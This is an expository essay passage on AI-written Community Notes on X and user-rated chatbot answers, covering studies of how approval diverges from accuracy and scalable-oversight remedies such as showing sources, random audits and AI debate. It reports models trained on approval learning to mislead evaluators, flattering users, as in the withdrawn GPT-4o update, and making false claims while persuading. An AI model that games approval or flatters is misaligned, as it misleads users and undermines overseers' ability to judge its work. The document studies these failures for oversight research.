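All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for incorrect information. Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and a more neutral tone, but those who disliked a note were about equally likely to call it incorrect whether an AI or a human had written it. Since AI notes got fewer unfavourable ratings, complaints about errors probably made up a somewhat smaller share of all their ratings. The pattern is the same in Purnell's larger dataset, where multiplying the share of "not helpful" ratings by the share of those that mention incorrect information gives about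 10% of all ratings for AI notes and 11% for human ones.

But raters can only report errors they notice, so these tags are weak evidence that AI notes are as accurate as human ones. They also can't rule out the kind of error that Li and colleagues warned about.

Published ratings of news outlets give some independent support to the preference for the AI notes' sources. On a scale from 0 to 5 for factual reporting, the AI notes' sources averaged 3.48 and the human notes' sources 3.21. But only 58% of the AI notes' links and 38% of the human notes' links led to a rated site. Human notes linked to posts on X in 18.7% of cases, compared with 4.2% for AI notes, and such a post has no outlet rating even when it is the best proof that a video is old.

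Measurable features of the notes, such as length and number of links, explained only a modest part of the AI notes' advantage. Controlling for them reduced the estimated advantage among politically neutral raters from 0.104 to 0.088 on the 0-to-1 rating scale. The remainder could reflect better research, or polish that these features don't capture.

The advantage was clearest on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are plentiful, and minimal on posts about AI-generated content. These results all come from one AI writer. The researchers refer readers to Gong and Wu (2026) for a descriptive analysis of the platform's other AI writers, whose workings are mostly hidden.

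### Fewer ratings for each approved note

Raters' time is limited, so the number of ratings needed per approved note matters. Purnell found that AI notes needed 304 ratings for each approved note, while human notes needed 908. Each figure is the average number of ratings per note (about 55 for AI notes and about 81 for human notes) divided by the approval rate (18.0% for AI notes and 8.9% for human notes). Most of the difference comes from the AI notes' higher approval rate.

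The approval rates are hard to compare because people and AI writers do different work. X lets AI writers propose notes only on posts they consider misleading, whereas about 18% of the human notes said that a post was *not* misleading. AI writers also choose from posts on which users have already asked for a note or raised doubts. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, human notes had a higher approval rate than AI notes on the same posts, though they also had the advantage of arriving earlier.

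Purnell also calculates that raters approved 88.8% of AI notes that reached a verdict, compared with 68.5% of human ones, and treats this percentage as a measure of quality. Purnell estimates that the AI notes' efficiency could save between $577,000 and $3.4 million in professional fact-checking labour. That estimate makes sense only if an approved note is about as reliable as a professional fact-check. A writer skilled at helpfulness hacking would score very well on both measures, because its false notes would win approval quickly and with few objections.

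The Community Writer's efficiency has the same limitation. It used 22% of all ratings in June to produce 52% of approved notes, partly because it withdraws failing notes before more people rate them. Miller and colleagues also report that when it and another writer both proposed a lasting note on a post, it was first 60% of the time, and that its notes received 55% of all views of approved notes. These are benefits if the notes are correct, since an early correction reaches more people, but an early mistake also reaches more people.

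### Letting raters revise the drafts

X has also tried letting people improve AI notes and then rate them again. These collaborative notes start when an experienced note writer flags a post. Grok drafts a note, and an automated check rejects drafts that a model estimates to be inaccurate. Contributors then rate the published draft and can suggest changes, which Grok may use in a new version.

In principle, this should help with accuracy, because contributors can point out a figure they know is wrong. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of such notes up to 5 May 2026. About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim and 7% criticised a source, but 48.8% contained neither a link nor a claim that could be tested.

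Grok adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised sources, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a moral or personal judgement. The final versions had higher helpfulness scores than the first drafts.

To find out what raised the scores, De and colleagues analysed 285 revisions that used at least one suggestion. Revisions that responded to a challenge to the note's claim gained about 0.085 points more than other revisions, and those that made a formatting or editorial change gained 0.081 more. The gain for responding to criticism of a source was not statistically significant, and suggestions with verifiable evidence did not produce significantly larger gains than suggestions without it.

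We would expect this if raters reward presentation about as much as substance, but the sample is small and the revisions were not randomly assigned. De and colleagues measured helpfulness and speed but not accuracy, so a revision that corrected an error nobody had noticed would make the note more accurate without improving its score.

Few collaborative notes reached readers. Raters approved 1.8% of them, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. A shortage of raters probably explains much of this. According to Miller and colleagues, a note in practice needs about ten ratings to be approved, but the median collaborative note had only five raters across all its versions. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. The low approval rate therefore doesn't show that the notes were bad. Of the posts with a collaborative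 note, 76.5% had no other note.

### How well the safeguards catch errors

Human raters stop some false AI notes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found that raters had voted down notes by AI writers that called Donald Trump a "private citizen" or said his presidency had ended in January 2021, although he was serving his second term. But almost any American rater could spot those mistakes without opening a link, so these cases are weak evidence that raters catch errors that take work to find.

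A note can also do harm without being approved. In October 2025, an AI writer proposed a note wrongly claiming that a new MSNBC video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see it while it was pending, and screenshots of it spread. Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that he later deleted. The AI writer eventually corrected itself.

Some developers check sources before raters see a note. Young's *World's First AI Community Note* describes a program that opens the page a note cites, extracts the text and uses a model to judge whether that text supports the note. Such a check would probably have caught the bus note, though the model can also make mistakes.

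Finding a good source may be harder for a program than for a person. DiResta built an AI writer for the 2026 midterm elections, in which several models select posts, draft notes and check one another's work. DiResta approves each note before it goes to raters. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and officials often explain incidents in social media posts that the program can't always read. It then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere. An AI writer that depends on speed and approval might instead cite the closest page it can open.

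Even a well-sourced note may not win approval. DiResta points out that AI writers produced some of the corrections of the Los Angeles rumour that never did. If raters reject accurate notes on a divisive subject, a writer trying to keep its quota has a reason to avoid that subject, even when readers need a correction.

Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026) thought AI writers could produce more notes, faster, but worried about factual errors and wanted people to review the notes. People do review them on X, but these reviewers are the same raters whose approval the AI writers are trying to win. Li and colleagues suggest helping raters more, for example by having one AI system criticise a note while another defends it.

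### Why audits of human notes don't settle the question

None of these studies shows that helpfulness hacking is happening on X. AI notes may be more accurate than human ones, since the programs research every claim and tend to cite better outlets. But neither *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* nor Miller and colleagues' paper independently audits whether the notes are true. Miller and colleagues instead cite the earlier JAMA audit of notes on COVID-19 vaccines as evidence that Community Notes are accurate.

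That audit covered notes that volunteers wrote before X admitted AI writers, mostly on posts with obvious errors. The Community Writer covers every kind of subject and chooses posts by how likely they are to get an approved note. The low error rate of people correcting vaccine myths in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of a model writing on wars, celebrities and elections in 2026.

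Purnell found that every AI note had at least one link, compared with 87.8% of human notes, so the presence of a link can't help raters tell an AI writer's correct notes from its wrong ones. Neutral language may stop being a useful cue for the same reason. Even if raters were good at judging human notes, they could be worse at judging notes from a model trained to display the features they like.

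The possible harm is large enough to measure. In four weeks of June, raters approved the Community Writer's notes on roughly 3,600 posts. If 3% of those notes were wrong, about 110 false notes would have appeared with raters' approval, and at 6% there would have been about 220. The approval rate, speed and rating effort that Miller and colleagues report could be the same in either case.

To compare the accuracy of AI-written and human-written notes, experts would need to check a random sample of approved notes of both kinds without knowing who wrote them. They would judge whether each note is true and whether its sources support it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 3% and 6%, they would need about 750 notes of each kind. X already publishes the notes, so researchers could draw the sample without the company's help.

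## AI answers judged by people who cannot check them

A note on X needs ratings from several people before the public can see it, but a chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who asked because they didn't know the answer. That reader may click a thumbs-up or choose between two replies, and AI companies use these judgements to compare and train models. If users prefer answers for reasons unrelated to correctness, the comparisons will be misleading. Training on those preferences also changes the answers, and could make wrong ones harder to spot.

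### Votes for answers with more citations

On the website Search Arena, users put a question to two unnamed AI systems that can search the web, then vote for the answer they prefer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 12,652 votes on 13 models, collected between March and May 2025. The researchers don't treat the winning answer as the correct one, since only about a fifth of the questions were simple factual lookups and many of the rest asked for advice or analysis.

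They analysed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score *s* and predicts the chance that answer A beats answer B as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The researchers then estimated how much different features add to an answer's score. The last column below converts each feature's coefficient into a win rate for an answer that leads by one unit of that feature, on the study's normalised scale, and is otherwise equal.

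| Feature | Coefficient | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of cited sources | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.29 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.27 | 57% |
| Citing Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48% |

Users favoured answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations were associated with votes almost as strongly as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with votes.

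The comparison of supporting and irrelevant citations comes from about 800 conversations. An AI model read the cited pages and labelled each citation. Labelling mistakes would make the two coefficients look more alike than they are, because some supporting citations would be counted as irrelevant. Longer answers also have room for more citations of both kinds. Miroyan and colleagues describe their results as correlations, but in Li and Aral's experiment, invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones, which suggests that the links themselves have some effect.

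The votes are also noisy. Three experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreement is natural, since only the user knows what they wanted from the answer. Other votes may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people's ratings of identical content spanned the entire scale, and suggests that raters may have no real opinion about a routine fact or a greeting. Such random votes would weaken the association with citations, so they can't explain it.

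### Helpful answers with poor sources in 2023

Researchers had noticed similar problems in the first AI search engines. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 questions to each of four systems. Their 34 annotators rated how helpful and informative each answer was, from 1 to 5, before comparing its sentences with the cited pages.

| System | Perceived helpfulness | Citations that supported their sentence | Sentences with full support |
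|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Annotators rated YouChat's answers the most helpful, although its citations fully supported only one sentence in nine. Across the four systems, the correlation between helpfulness and citation accuracy was −0.96, but with only four data points the 95% interval runs from nearly −1 to about zero. The helpfulness scores also differed by less than 0.3 points.

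Liu and colleagues also explain how careful raters could find well-cited answers less helpful. Bing Chat often copied text from the pages it cited, so its citations usually supported its sentences, but the copied text sometimes didn't address the question. When asked what drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution, so an annotator would be right to find that answer less helpful.

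The annotators measured whether sources supported the answers, not whether the answers were true. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) checked correctness by comparing ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions with the answers the askers had accepted on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. The free version of ChatGPT at the time used GPT-3.5, and the sample deliberately included many obscure and recent questions, so the figure doesn't show how often current models are wrong.

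The more lasting result comes from their user study, in which 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and overlooked its errors 39% of the time. When asked why they had preferred wrong answers, they said the answers were comprehensive and well worded. But they preferred the human answers overall and rated them as more correct, and 12 people are too few for precise estimates.

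### Expert readers who could open the sources

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) allows these findings to be compared with the votes of specialists. It analysed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between pairs of AI answers to scientific questions. The researchers had access to the cited papers, and both answers in a pair drew on the same retrieved documents.

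These voters preferred answers with fewer citations. When an answer's lead in citations grew by one standard deviation, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar increase in the diversity of its sources raised that chance by 1.8 points. The analysis held length and content constant.

The two studies counted different things, although their results seem to contradict each other. Search Arena counted the sources cited, while Hou and colleagues counted every citation and measured diversity separately. An answer that cited one paper ten times would do badly on Hou and colleagues' measures and gain nothing from the repetition on Search Arena's. Expert voters may be harder to impress with links, or they may dislike repetition.

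In a smaller set of 169 votes, people who had or were studying for doctorates also penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, a fault readers can spot without opening a source. Neither set of votes shows whether experts noticed when an answer cited a real, relevant-looking paper that didn't support the text. That was the most common fault in the AI-written Wikipedia articles that Wiki Education checked.

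Companies often use AI models in place of human voters because they cost less. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four open models, which saw the answers but not the sources. All four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the experts did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points. One model penalised a higher number of citations by 12.8 points, while the number hardly affected the judgments of two others. An AI judge that can't open the sources has to rely on how the citations look, as a hurried person does.

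### How training on approval works

Companies train chatbots on judgements like these with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Li and colleagues adapted for Community Notes. They first train a reward model to predict people's ratings or choices, often with the same formula that Search Arena used to analyse votes. They then adjust the chatbot to produce more high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

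Nobody needs to check the answers during this last stage, so the method is practical to use on a large scale, but raters' usual mistakes go uncaught.

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions, 600 of them correctly. When its answers are plain, raters approve 70% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. When it adds a fluent explanation and some links to respectable sources, they approve 90% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. Training teaches the model to add the explanation and links every time, but the model doesn't learn any new facts.

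| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 420 of 600 | 540 of 600 |
| Wrong approvals | 120 of 400 | 280 of 400 |
| Total approved | 540 | 820 |
| **Share of approved answers that are wrong** | **22%** | **34%** |

Adding an explanation and links to the model's answers raises approval from 54% to 82%, while correctness stays at 60%. Approval rises by 20 points when the model is right and by 40 points when it is wrong, which is when the explanation and links do the most harm.

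The effect of training on approval depends partly on whether the model can also learn to find the right answer. Raters in the example approve 90% of correct answers with links but only 70% of wrong ones with links, so training rewards correctness as well as links. If training also corrected 300 of the 400 wrong answers, raters would approve 810 correct answers and 70 wrong ones, and only 8% of the approved answers would be wrong.

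### Evaluators before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both whether evaluators approved of a model's answers and whether those answers were correct. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage but only three minutes, too little time to read it all. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run their own tests.

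The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten students who could program in Python. The researchers paid them more for correct verdicts. Each group judged the answers a model gave to 250 questions before and after training, without knowing which version had written each answer.

For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena, the site that hosts Search Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the human evaluators, who mostly wrote a few simple tests.

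| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes for the reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

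The evaluators' comments suggest that before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often clumsy, sometimes defending one option and then the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and the quotations and statistics it made up were more relevant. Wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

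### Could the model have learned to be right?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results and found that the software cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens during training. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the passage. The reading model therefore had little chance of earning reward by answering correctly, but it could still learn to write convincing answers.

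They repeated the training for the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed close to 50%. When they cut the passage again but kept their other changes, accuracy remained near chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full passage.

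Wen and colleagues responded that the limits were deliberate, because real raters often lack the time to consult a long text. That is a good reason to hide the passage from the reward model, which stands in for a rater who can't check, but a weaker reason to hide it from the model that answers, because a company whose raters are short of time would still want its model to read the whole document.

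The new experiment contradicts the finding that training left correctness unchanged in one of the three cases. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know how often people would approve the retrained model's remaining errors. With 72% accuracy, the model still answers more than a quarter of the questions incorrectly, and those answers might be as persuasive as before.

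The programming result has held up better, though nobody has repeated it with the flaws fixed. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. But most descriptions were complete, so the model could often have learned to write correct programs. Rewarding it for passing two easy tests did little to encourage this.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that training on feedback raised both satisfaction and misleading language. After training, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%. In a set of tasks about products for sale, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and "paltering" (using true statements to give a false impression). These are measures of language, so we can't infer from them how many more people believed something false.

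### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because its answers were too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, including rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company thinks the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

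User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The small group of users who tried the model liked it, and it generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of those tests measured flattery. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

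OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, usage data and other signals, including user feedback, had led the company to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. User feedback, which had helped cause the problem, also helped reveal it once the company was looking at many more users.

We can't tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI reports in neither statement how many answers were false, so the case is better evidence that user approval can reward agreement than of any particular loss of accuracy.

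### When persuasion costs accuracy

A model can also learn to persuade people rather than win their approval. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

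The most effective instruction was to present facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive, and did better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values. But it also lowered accuracy. With this instruction, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

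The researchers tested several other methods as well:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing each reply with a reward model for persuasion | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Using the March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Telling a model to invent information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

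The first and third rows concern open Llama models. The reward model was like the one in RLHF, except that it predicted changes of opinion. At each turn it chose among at least 12 replies written by a model that stayed the same. Persuasion rose and accuracy fell slightly. The second row compares two versions that OpenAI had trained differently, so we don't know which part of the training caused the larger drop in accuracy. Both versions came before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

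False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. A model told to make things up produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasiveness rose with the total number of factual claims, and that false claims gave no extra advantage once they accounted for this total. A model that tries to fill a conversation with facts may make false claims because it runs out of true ones.

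Participants still heard more false claims in the most persuasive combinations, roughly 6.6 per conversation compared with 0.9 on average. The models made 22.1 factual claims per conversation in these combinations, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. Participants had little chance to check the claims during a conversation that typically lasted about nine minutes.

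Persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict. Among models the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations improved accuracy without making the models less persuasive. In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, at changing people's attitudes.

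### Tasks on which approval and correctness agree

Users often prefer the better-informed answer. Miroyan and colleagues entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in Search Arena without web access. Against models that could search, it won 90 comparisons, lost 126 and tied 99. Its disadvantage was clearest on factual lookups, where current information matters most.

That result could reflect a preference for visible links, but the researchers also hid the citations in a comparison on a general chat site between Gemini with web access and the same model without it. Users had no clear preference overall, but on factual lookups they still preferred the version that could search. They seem to have responded to the answers' content, such as precise dates and figures. Precision, like a link, is only a cue to accuracy, since an invented figure can be just as precise. The researchers didn't check whether the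 preferred answers were true, but a model that has looked something up probably has a better chance of being right.

Length also mattered less for factual lookups, with a coefficient of 0.156 instead of 0.334, possibly because people who want a date know that a longer answer isn't a better one.

Developers don't have to rely on approval when they can check answers another way. Wen and colleagues also trained their models on correctness. They rewarded a reading model only for choosing the right answer and a programming model only for passing all the tests. Correctness improved, and evaluators approved wrong answers far less often than after training on imitated human approval. For programs, evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether their judgments were right.

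On the reading questions, though, approval hardly rose even as the model gave more correct answers. Training rewarded only the choice of answer, so the model's explanations stayed unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. A company that compared the two kinds of training by approval alone would have picked the model that misled its evaluators more.

Rewarding correctness requires an answer key or a test, which most questions in Search Arena didn't have. A developer can reward good sourcing more directly, but the choice of standard matters. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) collected people's views on whether 6,000 sentences needed a citation and used them to train models. The models' behaviour moved closer to those preferences. This training teaches a model where readers want a link, but someone still has to open the linked page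 to check whether it supports the sentence.

### How rating an AI answer differs from rating a note

Checking an answer takes much longer than rating it, so chatbot users, like raters on X, have reason to go by visible cues such as links and length. Many of them also get no feedback on accuracy, and in the experiments on advisers, confidence was most persuasive when such feedback was missing. Someone who asks about medieval mining may never learn that the answer was wrong, whereas a programmer may find out within minutes when the program crashes.

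Unlike a rater on X, the person who rates a chatbot's answer knows what they wanted to find out. That makes them a good judge of whether the answer is relevant and clear, but it doesn't help them judge whether it is true.

Cross-party scoring has no counterpart in a private chat, because each answer has only one reader. Suppose two people with opposite politics ask a chatbot about the same disputed election count, and it tells each of them what they hope to hear. Both give it a thumbs-up, so the approval rate is 100% even though at least one of the answers is wrong. On X, raters from the other side would see each claim, and the bridging algorithm would probably withhold both. Flattery that depends on the user's views is the kind of error that algorithm handles best.

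Chatbot answers also lack public review. The Community Writer's models learned from past ratings, but its notes still go to strangers, any of whom might open a link and report a mistake. If a chatbot gives the same false figure to a thousand people in separate conversations, each has to discover the mistake alone. OpenAI noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days because it appeared in a great many conversations. A false figure in an otherwise sensible answer is much less likely to show up in the company's usage data, particularly if the users were satisfied.

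## Ways to help raters judge claims they cannot check

Someone rating a chatbot's answer without help is unlikely to notice a false figure in it. Researchers who study *scalable oversight* look for ways to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge on their own, and most of these methods could also help a volunteer rate a note on X. A method works if raters approve fewer wrong claims without rejecting many more correct ones. Greater trust does not show that a method works, because even invalid links can increase trust.

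### Showing raters the cited passage

X asks raters whether a note is helpful and asks about accuracy only in optional checkboxes. It could instead show raters the source passage a note relies on, then ask whether the passage supports the note, whether the note is true, and finally whether it is helpful. *Beyond the Crowd* used a similar order for health notes, though with AI judges. It also suggests requiring moderators to inspect the evidence before they approve an AI-drafted note.

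In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how the passage affects people's judgments. They showed 162 people AI-written answers to questions about science articles and asked which answers were correct. About 30% of them were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and a third saw an AI-written explanation. The figures in the last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates.

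| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who read the AI explanations accepted most of the wrong answers. When they approved an answer, the odds that it was correct rose by a factor of only about 1.6 by the earlier formula, compared with 4.4 for people who saw the paragraphs and 3.5 for people who had the full article.

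Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but instructed that AI to justify every answer, right or wrong. This put the explanations at an unfair disadvantage, and a neutral explanation might do less harm.

The paragraphs had an advantage because every article contained the right answer, which a good selection could use to expose a wrong one. But the fire service's page contains no figure for engine types, so a rater who saw three paragraphs from it couldn't tell whether the figure was missing from the page or only from the selection.

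*Human-AI Complementarity* comes closer to testing whether evidence helps people judge truth. The researchers built an AI fact-checker and asked people to rate 280 sentences it was unsure about. Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the fact-checker's search results and quotations, but not its verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. The quotations helped when the hidden verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

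After the same pool of raters had practised, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences. Showing evidence may therefore help occasional raters most.

People also have to read the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents beside each claim, one click away in the same window. Of their 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people followed links to outside sources.

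Even so, participants accepted 35.7% of the AI system's wrong predictions, compared with 73.4% of its correct ones. Half of the predictions were wrong, so about a third of the accepted ones were wrong. Everyone in the study could open the documents, so we can't tell how much the documents helped.

*Attribution Gradients* (2025) lets readers expand a citation into an excerpt, and then expand the excerpt's own citations. In a lab study, people who used this design wrote substantially better revisions of AI-generated claims. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted chatbot answers less when they checked the citations, although people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check.

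Asking about truth separately may help less than showing the passage. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, annotators marked several types of error separately. When researchers swapped in answers to a different question, annotators correctly marked them as irrelevant, but their marks for some unrelated errors changed too. They seem to have formed a general impression of each answer and let it affect their judgment of each error type. Asking about truth before helpfulness is a plausible approach, but none of these experiments tested it by varying the order of the questions.

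### Auditing a random sample

A platform can also measure how often raters are wrong without changing the rating form. Suppose it approves 1,000 notes in a month, and experts check 200 of them, chosen at random, and find that ten are wrong. The platform would estimate that 5% of approved notes are wrong, with a 95% interval from about 2.4% to 9.0%. That is about 50 of the month's 1,000 approved notes, though the number could plausibly be as low as 24 or as high as 90.

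To judge the raters as well, the experts need a random sample of rejected notes. The table shows two results they might get.

| | Half of the rejected notes are correct | 95% of the rejected notes are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct notes approved | 950 of 2,950 (32%) | 950 of 4,750 (20%) |
| Wrong notes approved | 50 of 2,050 (2.4%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |

In the first case, approval multiplies the odds that a note is correct by about 13. In the second, raters approve correct and wrong notes at the same rate, so approval gives no information about whether a note is correct. The audit of approved notes found the same 5% in both cases.

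The interval also leaves out the experts' mistakes. At the 95% accuracy assumed in the earlier example, all ten apparent errors could be false alarms. Having two experts judge each note independently and a third settle disagreements would reduce this problem, but it would cost two or three times as much.

Once the platform has audited enough items, it can give better raters more influence. If a rater approves a share *a* of correct notes and *b* of wrong ones, their approval should add log(*a*/*b*) to a note's score, and their rejection should add log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)), which is negative for any rater who does better than chance. Someone who approves 90% of correct notes and 30% of wrong ones has an *a*/*b* ratio of three. The poor raters in the earlier example have a ratio of four to three, so nearly four of their approvals would add as much as one from the better rater.

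This sum assumes that raters make independent mistakes. If four people approve a note because of the same link, counting their votes separately exaggerates the evidence.

Weights based on audits would still restore influence to the careful rater in the earlier example, whose ratings X's algorithm discarded because the rater had rejected popular but wrong notes.

Most raters will have rated only a few of the 200 audited notes. Platforms can get more data on each rater by planting items whose answers they already know. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes a test of this kind, in which researchers inserted false error marks into translation ratings. Raters removed most of the false marks, but a minority often left them in place. A platform could give such raters more training or less weight.

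Researchers have also selected raters by comparing them with experts. For *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), raters judged whether each answer was plausible, whether its quotation supported it, and which answer they preferred. The researchers kept raters who agreed with them at least 85% of the time. Raters chosen this way will also tend to share the researchers' mistakes.

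Choosing better raters added little in Allen and colleagues' crowds of 26, so selecting and weighting raters should matter most when there are fewer ratings, as with notes that have five or ten or chatbot answers that have one.

### Letting two AIs argue

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a less knowledgeable judge decides which is right. They assumed that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly. The judge then only has to follow an argument, which is easier than researching the question. Li and colleagues suggested the same approach for X, with one AI criticising a note and another defending it.

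Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran debates about COVID-19 claims in four steps:

1. The judge called a claim true or false and gave a confidence level from 0 to 100.
2. One copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. Both could cite reference sources.
3. The judge could question either side, and the exchange continued for three rounds.
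4. The judge gave a final verdict, a new confidence level and a written reason.

The 68 judges included equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views on COVID-19. They completed 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single AI adviser. The researchers randomly assigned the single adviser to argue for the true or the false answer. The last two rows of the table combine subgroups that Rahman and colleagues report separately.

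| | Judges correct before | Judges correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Single adviser arguing for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser arguing for the false answer | 61% | 37% |

Judges were much more accurate with debate than with a single adviser, but mainly because that adviser was wrong about half the time. If judges responded the same way to an adviser who was right 70% of the time, they would be about 70% accurate, the same as with debate. Many AI systems are right more often than that on ordinary questions. Debate is more useful when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, or when training on approval may have made its mistakes persuasive.

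A session took about 11 minutes, and the debaters had sources that the judges did not receive directly. Rahman and colleagues did not test a group that spent the same time reading those sources, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time and evidence.

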